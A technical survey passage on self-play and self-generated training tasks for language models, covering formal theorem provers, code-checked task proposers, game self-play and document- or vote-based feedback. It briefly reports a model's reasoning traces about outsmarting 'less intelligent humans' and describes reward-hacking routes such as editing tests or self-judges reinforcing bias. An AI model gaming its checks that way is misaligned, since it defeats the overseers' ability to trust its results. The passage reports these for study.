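A prover needs a new statement for each attempt, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Because people had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, Hubert and colleagues trained a version of DeepMind's Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, which is called automatic formalization. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50. The translator then improved through a loop like STaR's. It translated problems that already had an expert translation, and AlphaProof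 tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. The researchers added the translations that passed to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements by translating each problem many times. Many of the translations were wrong. When Hubert and colleagues tested it on 50 IMO problems, 60% of its translations were right overall, including 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

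These errors did much less damage than errors in an answer key would. If somebody changes a question by accident, its old answer may no longer be correct, and training on that answer would then teach the model something false. A mistranslated Lean statement is still precise, so AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it, and the kernel checks the attempt as reliably as any other. AlphaProof chose at random which of the two to attempt, and dropped a statement once it had disproved it.

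The search differs from AlphaZero's because a proof has no opponent and a tactic can split one goal into several, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If the two parts need three and five more tactics, the score after the split is −5, rather than the sum of −8, and the score before it is −6 because the splitting tactic counts too. Two parts of four tactics each would score −4 after the split, so this rule favours tactics that divide the work evenly. At a split, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if any part does.

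AlphaProof spent most of its effort on statements that it proved only some of the time. It gave lower priority to statements it had mastered and those it never solved, and it allowed a longer search after each failure. Failed attempts did not enter the training data.

The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems for it took more computation, about 100,000 TPU-days.

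### Training on a single problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further to adapt its network to that problem. A language model first writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations and statements that might serve as steps in the proof. AlphaProof then runs its usual loop on these variants and the original problem. People contributed 791 examples of problems paired with useful variants to guide the language model.

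Hubert and colleagues measured how extra computation affected performance on three test sets. The IMO set has 258 past problems, none of them geometry, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

| Average computation per problem | MiniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
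| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At 500 TPU-days per problem, the 258 IMO problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. Increasing the compute per problem from 50 to 500 TPU-days added 4.4 percentage points on the IMO set and 10.6 on the Putnam set.

DeepMind gave an earlier version of the system the 2024 IMO problems within days of their release. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though their attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator successfully translated the three problems that AlphaProof later solved.

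Some of the problems, such as "find all functions with this property", ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones in ten minutes each. It eliminated 99% of them for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which earns a silver medal and is one point short of gold.

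### Systems that write their own conjectures

All of AlphaProof's training statements derive from problems that people wrote, even if a model translated them. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, which starts from axioms alone. It works in three small fields: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Its language model begins with random weights and both writes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

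A randomly initialized model would produce mostly gibberish, so at each step Minimo lets it choose only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Training rewards conjectures that the model can prove only with difficulty, so the conjectures have to become harder as the prover improves. AlphaProof discards failed searches, but Minimo picks out intermediate results that those searches did establish and trains on them as if they had been the goal.

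In all three fields, Minimo's conjectures became harder and its prover became stronger. People supplied only the axioms, the formal language and the proof checker. Minimo is the closest mathematical counterpart to AlphaZero, but the three fields are tiny compared with Mathlib, and a conjecture can be hard to prove without being interesting.

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by Dong and Ma (2025), works in Lean on a much larger scale and relies on more human input. One language model is both conjecturer and prover. Given a known theorem and its proof, it writes a related conjecture, then makes several attempts to prove it. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover barely manages to prove, and the prover trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. Requena and colleagues describe this as an adaptive curriculum, meant to overcome the shortage of correct formal proofs. As with DeepSeek's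 questions, the prover would learn little from conjectures it always or never proves.

Dong and Ma report that STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of automatically translated problems. The best earlier result, from expert iteration without conjectures, was 13.2%. But STP started from a language model that had already learned to write Lean proofs, and its conjectures began as variations on existing statements. STP gets more training out of a limited amount of human mathematics, though improvement eventually levels off in long runs of this kind, for reasons a later section explains.

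### Formal provers in late 2026

MiniF2F can no longer separate the best provers. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover, the same as AlphaProof's best result. Such scores may be partly due to familiarity with the problems. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered MiniF2F's test problems while keeping their general character, and every prover they tested lost accuracy.

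PutnamBench, a larger collection of Putnam problems in Lean, still shows clear differences between systems. Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 of its 672 problems (14%), although it scored 93.0% on MiniF2F. Hilbert, the leading open-source system according to Requena and colleagues, solved about 46% in a single run and 70% with up to 1,840 runs. The overall leader, Aleph Prover, has no published technical report.

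The top-ranked systems on PutnamBench write whole proofs, read Lean's error messages and revise. General-purpose language models can now do this without special training in Lean. Requena and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop of this kind on 100 random PutnamBench problems. Revising after errors helped far more than starting new attempts. Letting the model keep notes on its failures gave the next largest gain, and tools for searching Mathlib added less. These loops also avoid the problem that specialised provers can soon become outdated because Lean and Mathlib change so often.

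For competition problems, computation now seems to limit provers more than the supply of statements does. Translators and variant generators can produce millions of statements, but the prover has to attempt each one and Lean has to check the attempts. NanoProof, which follows AlphaProof's search closely, used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation and solved 50.8% of MiniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. The two systems also differ in their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

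The speed of checking can limit how much verified data can be produced. Leang and colleagues built a set of about 800,000 examples verified in Lean, and say that Lean's checking speed limited its size. To enlarge it, they generated variants of the statements and had their own model write the proofs, which they did not check in Lean before training on them. When they later checked a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% were valid. Skipping the check made the dataset about two and a half times as large but left wrong proofs in the training data.

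Outside competition mathematics, faithful statements are harder to obtain. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the IMO geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary vocabulary, such as incircles, which made many olympiad geometry problems impractical to state in Lean. Combinatorics was the weakest area for both the automatic translator and AlphaProof's proving. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 20.3% of the IMO's combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Experts wrote the statements for this test, so translation errors in the test cannot explain the gap. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less useful practice, or combinatorics may be harder to prove in Lean.

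The gap is wider in more advanced mathematics. The FATE problem sets cover abstract and commutative algebra at three difficulty levels. Requena and colleagues report that popular open-source provers solve about half of the easiest set, 3% of the middle one and none of the hardest, though a newer version of Seed-Prover does much better. Research also requires new concepts, which somebody has to define in Lean before a system can state theorems about them.

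## Models that write their own tasks and check them by running code

Several recent systems train on tasks that a model writes and a computer checks by running code. For example, a model can write a program and an input, then ask what the program returns. Running the program gives the answer, so nobody has to write it by hand. These systems divide the work between a proposer, which writes the tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The conjecturer and prover in STP had the same two roles, and as in STP, one model usually plays both.

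A proposer may write tasks that are impossible or have wrong answers. It may also write tasks that are too easy or too hard for the solver to learn from.

### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, dealt with both problems for agents that move around simulated environments. One version of the agent, Alice, sets a task by doing it. In a small maze, she might open a door, turn off a light and then stop. A second version, Bob, has his own weights and takes over from there. If the environment is reversible, he has to put everything back as it was. If the program can reset the maze, Bob starts where Alice started and has to reach the state she stopped in. The task must be possible in this second case, because Alice has just done it. Nobody has to write a test, since the program only compares two states.

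The rewards depend on the number of steps each of them takes, t_A for Alice and t_B for Bob:

Bob: −γ · t_B

Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant γ only scales the reward. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps Alice left him. Suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 and Bob needs 25, she earns 15γ. If she takes 10 and he fails, t_B is 70 and she earns 60γ. If she takes 30 and he fails, t_B is 50 and she earns only 20γ. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Once he does it as fast as she does, it earns her nothing and she has to find another.

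Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that, in small, deterministic environments, training should end at a point where neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. At that point Alice must earn zero, because if Bob were slower than her on a task she sets, he could improve by taking a shorter route. Bob must also take the quickest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could earn a reward by setting a task on which he is slow.

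In a test in a 25-position corridor, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because random walks seldom go far. A trained Alice kept setting longer trips. Practice with Alice reduced the number of attempts Bob needed at human-defined tasks, such as reaching a flag in the maze. The method works only where a program can reverse or reset the environment, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

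### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a language model in a similar way on short Python programs. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), each task comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that doubles the even numbers in a list and adds everything up. Given [1, 2, 4], it returns 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. A full round runs as follows:

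1. Propose: the model sees six earlier examples and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input.
2. Run: Python runs the program on the input and records the output.
3. Hide: the system removes the program, the input or the output, which leaves a question.
4. Solve: the same model, now with the solver's prompt, tries to supply the missing part.
5. Check: Python tests the answer.
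6. Update: reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, because some types are harder than others.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the recorded output |
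| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on inputs the solver has not seen |

In the abduction version of the example, [13] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4], because the program returns 13 for both. For induction, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description of what the program does. The system shows the solver only half of the resulting input-output pairs, so a program that just lists those examples will fail on the other half.

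Proposals have to pass three filters. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use any module on a forbidden list, which includes modules that could harm the machine. It must also return the same output when Python runs it twice, since otherwise the task would have no fixed answer. Two runs cannot prove that a program is deterministic, but the forbidden list also includes the modules for random numbers, dates and times.

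The researchers gave AZR one starting example, the identity function, which returns its input. The model used this example to write an initial set of tasks before training began. Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without an example.

### Rewarding the proposer

AZR estimates how hard a task is by letting the solver try it eight times. If s is the share of tries that succeed, the proposer's reward is

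r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task earns 0 if the solver fails all eight tries or succeeds in all eight. Two successes in eight tries give s = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. A proposal that fails one of the filters earns −1.

Tasks that are too easy or too hard would teach the solver little, as with STP's conjectures. Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but its highest value, 0.875, is for a task the solver solved once in eight tries.

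Alice earned the most from tasks that Bob failed, whereas AZR's proposer earns nothing for tasks that go unsolved. Alice had to take more steps herself to make a task harder, but a few lines of Python can scramble an input so thoroughly that nobody could recover it from the output. If AZR rewarded unsolved tasks, the proposer could easily collect that reward without teaching the solver anything.

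### How AZR compares with training on human problems

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a version of it with extra training on code. The other systems in the table used RLVR on problems that people had collected.

| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
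|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before AZR | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AZR, from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AZR, from Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1, from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The coder version averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best model trained on collected problems, and its coding average was 0.3 points above the best. Three models trained on human problems did better in mathematics, by up to 6.7 points. The overall comparison also mixes different starting models. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat AZR by 1.8 points. Training on about 8,500 human mathematics problems raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall average by 4.5 points, while AZR raised it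 by 3.2.

So AZR came close to matching the results of training on human-written tasks without using any, though it did not show that self-written tasks are better. The most surprising result is the gain in mathematics, because every task was about code. AZR raised the coder model's mathematics average by 15.2 points, whereas models trained on human coding problems gained only 0.65 on average. The tests allowed each model one answer per question, so we can't tell from them how much of this gain came from ability the base model already had. Yue and colleagues raised the same doubt about RLVR in general.

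Larger models gained more. The coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

### What "zero data" leaves in place

The "zero data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* refers only to the training after pretraining. AZR starts with a model that has already learned to write Python from human-written text and code. People also wrote the filters, the Python interpreter and the prompts for both roles, and chose the three task types.

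When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain 7B model with their full method, its overall average was 46.8. Training on deduction alone lowered it to 43.3, and replacing the model's own earlier examples with a fixed prompt lowered it to 43.8. Leaving the proposer untrained, so that only the solver's rewards changed the weights, lowered it by only 1.4 points.

The interpreter also checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B trained with AZR occasionally produced reasoning traces that worried the researchers, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need human oversight even if people no longer write the tasks.

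A model can also learn only a limited amount from an interpreter. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person might learn every detail of the language, but would not learn the knowledge in real software that does not follow from Python's rules.

### Planting bugs in real software

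Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) builds its tasks from the source code of real projects, each installed in an isolated container with everything the code needs to run. The proposer works out how to run the project's tests, changes the code so that some of them fail, and then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver gets the broken code and the test changes that would expose the bug, and has to make all the tests pass.

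SSR uses tests as the verifier and checks each bug before using it. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. If the bug involves several files, SSR restores each one separately and rejects the bug if restoring one of them fixes no failing test, since that file was not needed to cause the bug. SSR puts the original test files back before judging a repair, so the solver cannot pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, from which the solver could copy the correct code. A failed repair can become a new task, with the solver's mistakes added to the original bug.

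The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. SSR raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a baseline version trained on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, but SSR trained the model only on bugs specified by tests.

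When told only to introduce a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project gave better results.

With SSR, people don't have to describe each bug or choose tests for it. SSR still depends on the code and tests that the project's developers wrote. A bug counts only if it breaks one of those tests, so SSR can't create tasks from behaviour the developers never tested. People also have to install each project so that it runs.

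### Programs that come with a proof

Tests cover only some inputs, so a sorting program can pass three tests and still fail on a fourth list. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs the program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and any proof Verus needs. If Verus accepts it, the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

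As with Lean, this guarantee doesn't cover whether the specification is the right one. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that only requires the returned list to be in order.

Training is a form of expert iteration. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and the researchers train the original model on at most one verified solution to each. They don't use rejections as a training signal because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs. They never update the proposer's weights. Instead, they prompt it with 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by how often the solver succeeded, and request a new one at a chosen level.

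The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter coding model and started from 274 specifications. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt on two other problem sets.

| Training | MBPP-Verified | HumanEval-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| New specifications, verified solutions | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| New specifications, all solutions, checked or not | 11.3% | 7.8% |

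Without verification, the new specifications barely helped the model on the first set and made it worse on the second. The loop was otherwise the same, so this is unusually direct evidence of what a verifier contributes. People still supplied Verus and the problems that the starting specifications came from, but the model never trained on a human-written solution.

### Games and generated environments

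Self-play between two opponents needs no proposer, because each player's moves create the other's problems. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The game engine serves as the verifier, awarding 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The first player often has an advantage, so SPIRAL subtracts a running average of the rewards for each game and seat. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

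Training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5, while imitating 25,000 games by a larger model raised it to only 39.7. As in Molfetta and colleagues' experiment with the same base model, part of the gain may come from learning to answer as instructed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from SPIRAL. The human input is small but fixed, consisting of the three games and the engine that runs them.

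*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write more games, each fitting one of three templates based on SPIRAL's three games. The template's fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see. The model writes only the code that decides which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won.

Code that runs without errors may still implement the wrong game, so a second model from a different family writes its own version from the same description. The system plays both versions with identical random choices and rejects the game if their results ever differ. This check can miss an error that both models make. The method produced 26 new games and 336 variants, which differ from their parent games in rules, size or how the text presents the board.

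There are so many variants that the model plays each one too rarely for a reliable running average. GameSmith combines the results of a few recent games with a prediction based on the variant's rules and size. For example, if four other games from the same seat averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the two get equal weight and the expected result is 0.3. GameSmith then adjusts this estimate for the position on the board.

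Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. Most of the gain came from imitating a larger teacher model's games, which brought the score to 62.5, and self-play added the last 2.4 points. Imitating the same teacher on only SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6, so the new games added 1.9 points at the imitation stage. People still supplied the templates and tests.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts far fewer restrictions on the proposer. The model writes complete environments in Python, including what happens after each action and what counts as success. The paper cites reports that major AI laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver attempts the environment with and without it. The proposer's reward is the solver's average result with the hint minus its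 average result without it. If the solver succeeds in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it, the reward is 0.6. The reward is 0 for impossible environments, where the hint does not help, and for trivial ones, where the solver does not need it.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best system trained on a fixed set of environments. It also raised scores on two tests of tool use by 5.7 and 13.9 points.

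The weak point is the verifier, which the model writes as part of each environment. Python runs the code correctly, but the code may reward the wrong thing. SPADE checks that an environment is valid Python and runs, a kind of check that Li and colleagues consider insufficient. The hint helps rule out impossible tasks, but a hint that gave away an arbitrary password would also make a large difference without teaching the solver anything useful. SPADE also relies on human writing beyond the base model's pretraining, because it builds its environments from documents in a pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues found these documents critical to its success.

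### Long tasks with checkpoints

In a long task, the solver may do nearly everything right and still fail. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method close to Alice's. The proposer explores an environment, chooses a task and carries it out, saving the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end. In a simulated phone, for example, it might pay a friend and then tick the payment off a to-do list. The saved states serve as the verifier. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of checkpoints it reached.

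The checkpoints also reduce the number of groups from which GRPO learns nothing. If the solver succeeds with probability p and earns a reward only for success, all G attempts in a group earn the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, all G = 8 attempts fail about 66% of the time. With rewards for reaching checkpoints, two failed attempts can earn different rewards, so the solver can learn from them. But an attempt that reaches every checkpoint and misses the final state earns as much as a success.

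The researchers tested the method in a text-based household, a text-based science world and AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications.

| Training | Household (4B model) | Science (4B model) | AppWorld (30B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

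Human tasks were still better in all three environments, but self-written tasks came close in AppWorld, where the original data took five months of human effort to generate. Using both gave the best results, though that model also trained for longer.

The solver did much better when the proposer could act in the environment. When the proposer wrote AppWorld tasks from a description of the environment alone, the solver reached 29.5%. Letting the proposer carry out its own tasks raised this to 45.8%, and adding checkpoints raised it to 59.7%. The version without interaction also had to treat the solver's most common final state as the correct one, a practice discussed in the next section. For Explorer-Zero, people still had to build all three environments, along with their starting states and the rules for deciding whether two states match.

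### How much the choice of difficulty matters

AZR, SSR and Explorer-Zero all reward the proposer according to the solver's success rate, but they differ in which rate earns the highest reward. The table shows the reward for a valid task after eight tries. The Explorer-Zero figures exclude the small bonuses for declaring subtasks and using varied actions.

| Successes in 8 tries | AZR | SSR | Explorer-Zero |
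|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |

The exact formula for the proposer's reward may not matter much. SSR did almost as well when the reward depended only on whether the bug was valid. Its researchers suspect that a success rate from a few tries is too noisy, and that a single number gives the proposer little information about why a bug was hard. AZR lost only a little performance when its proposer was left untrained, which also suggests that the formula matters little. In Wilf and colleagues' experiments, removing the difficulty labels lowered the average score from 43.3 to 40.9, while always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it to 38.7. The labels gave only loose control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded in 36% of attempts at specifications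 meant to be hard and 55% at those meant to be easy. But Liu and colleagues report that SPADE's hint-based reward worked better than one based on the solver's recent progress, so a more informative measure of difficulty may help.

There is stronger evidence that a steady supply of new tasks helps. SSR's solver learned more from bugs that the current model kept producing than from a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs. Wilf and colleagues compared writing 1,000 specifications in a single batch with writing them in five batches of 200, training the solver after each batch. The solver solved 21.0% of the problems in the starting set with one batch and 42.3% with five.

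## Feedback when no program can check the answer

For most requests people make of a language model, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Python can run code and Lean can check a proof, but neither can evaluate a cover letter. A script can check the answer to a school word problem only if somebody has supplied the correct one. Systems that train on such tasks replace the verifier with another source of feedback, such as the model's own most common answer, a document written by people, or the preferences of a model acting as judge.

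### Majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train a model on mathematics questions without an answer key. They start with two copies of one base model: the Challenger, which writes the questions, and the Solver, which answers them. Each copy has its own weights, and the copies take turns to train:

1. Train the Challenger: it writes questions, and the Solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger for questions that divide the Solver's answers.
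2. Build a dataset: the Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the system treats as correct. A question stays in the dataset if between three and seven of the ten answers match its pseudo-label.
3. Train the Solver: it answers the remaining questions and earns 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

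If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 · |a − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. Huang and colleagues call a the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures only agreement. A Solver that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a = 1.

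Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to about 49, and its average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 26.3 to 31.2. AZR, which Zhao and colleagues train on answers checked by running code, reached 46.4 and 29.3 on the same tests. Without the filter in step 2, the general reasoning average fell to 26.7, barely above the untrained model's 26.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter also removes ambiguous questions, because answers to those tend to vary.

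The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then declined, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels also fell, from 79% to 63%. By then, more than a third of the answers the Solver was learning to give were wrong. This fall does not by itself show that the Solver had become worse, because the Challenger was also learning to write harder questions.

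### When the majority is wrong

A vote helps only if the correct answer is already the most common one. Take a question with two options and a Solver that picks the right one 60% of the time. In five independent tries, the chance that at least three are right is

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

A majority vote over the Solver's answers can give a better label than a single try. But if the Solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in only about 32% of votes. Training on these labels then tends to make the Solver give its most common answer more often, even when that answer is wrong.

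Voting can tolerate more errors when a question has many possible answers. If 40% of the tries reach the correct number and the other 60% are scattered over a dozen wrong ones, the correct number will usually get the most votes. Voting therefore works well for mathematics, as long as the errors are scattered.

The votes often share the same mistakes, because they all come from the same model. The 68% figure assumes a Solver that has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Another Solver might answer 60% of the questions correctly every time and repeat the same wrong answer to each of the rest. Its average accuracy is the same, but its majority answer is right on only 60% of the questions, however many votes it casts. Real models fall between these two cases.

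*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a video of a shell game, in which the viewer must track an object hidden under one of several moving cups. The program that generated the video also supplied the correct answer. Two of the model's eight answers were correct, but the majority vote chose a wrong one. R-Zero's filter would discard a question on which every answer made the same mistake, but it also discards questions that the Solver reliably gets right. It keeps the questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, where the majority answer is least trustworthy.

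Two later systems modify R-Zero's loop. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the Solver disagree, though the pseudo-label is still the majority answer across all variants. Disagreement may reveal an error that only some variants make, but an error they all make would go unnoticed. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) brings back some human data. Its Challenger receives a few human-written examples before it writes a question, and its Solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions.

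### Documents as the answer key

R-Zero's Challenger starts with the same information as its Solver, so it can't supply answers that are beyond the Solver. SPICE gives its Challenger an advantage by adding a passage from a document to its input. The Challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The same model then plays the Reasoner, which has to answer without the passage, and a program compares the two answers.

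One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question whose answer was simply the Moon's diameter. Later it generated a question about an alien planet whose moon and star are the same sizes as ours. The moon orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star during an eclipse, and the task is to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The correct option is the Earth–Sun distance in the passage, but the Reasoner has to work it out.

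The Challenger earns the most when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. If s is the share of correct answers, its reward is

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

With eight tries, four successes earn 1, a single success earns 0.37 and no success earns 0.04.

Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero and AZR on eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They ran all three systems themselves.

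| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | AZR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE also did better than training the same models on questions from a fixed, much larger Challenger with 32 billion parameters. In a separate test with the smallest Qwen model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents account for about three points. The Challenger's reward formula made a similar difference, as the average fell from 44.9 to 40.7 when Liu and colleagues replaced their formula with AZR's. In the AZR and SSR experiments, the exact formula had hardly seemed to matter. It may matter more here because SPICE's reference answers can be wrong. AZR's formula gives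 the highest reward to questions that the solver rarely gets right, and a question with a wrong reference answer can easily look like one of those.

SPICE has no independent check that a passage supports the Challenger's answer. It accepts any question in the right format, so if the Challenger misreads the passage, the answer key can be wrong. The reward offers some protection, since the Reasoner will seldom match an answer that is simply wrong. The passage itself may also be wrong or out of date.

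People wrote the 20,000 documents for other purposes, and nobody had to turn them into questions. The choice of documents affects what the model learns. Mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics average (53.4), and general ones gave the best average in general reasoning (37.0). Liu and colleagues say the method can work in any subject, but each answer still has to be a multiple-choice option, a number, an expression or a short piece of text. This means the method couldn't judge a newly written novel, although it could produce questions about an existing one.

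### Preferences in place of correct answers

A request for a poem has no short answer to take from a document. For such tasks, developers usually train on comparisons between two responses. A reward model learns from many comparisons to give each response a score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A is preferred to response B is

σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

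Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Comparisons from people are slow to collect, so researchers began to have models make them. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, does this with a short list of written principles. The model answers harmful requests, criticises and rewrites its answers using a principle, and then trains on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model picks which of two responses better follows a principle, and these choices train a reward model. The method removed the need for people to label harmful responses, but they still wrote the principles and compared responses for helpfulness.

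*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses one model as both writer and judge. The model writes several responses to each request and scores them, then learns to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest. The requests derive from a seed set that comes from outside the loop. Chu, Jeon and colleagues point out in *J-Zero* (2026) that training a model on its own scores can reinforce its biases as a judge. If it favors long answers when judging, it will learn to write them, and nothing in the loop will correct the bias.

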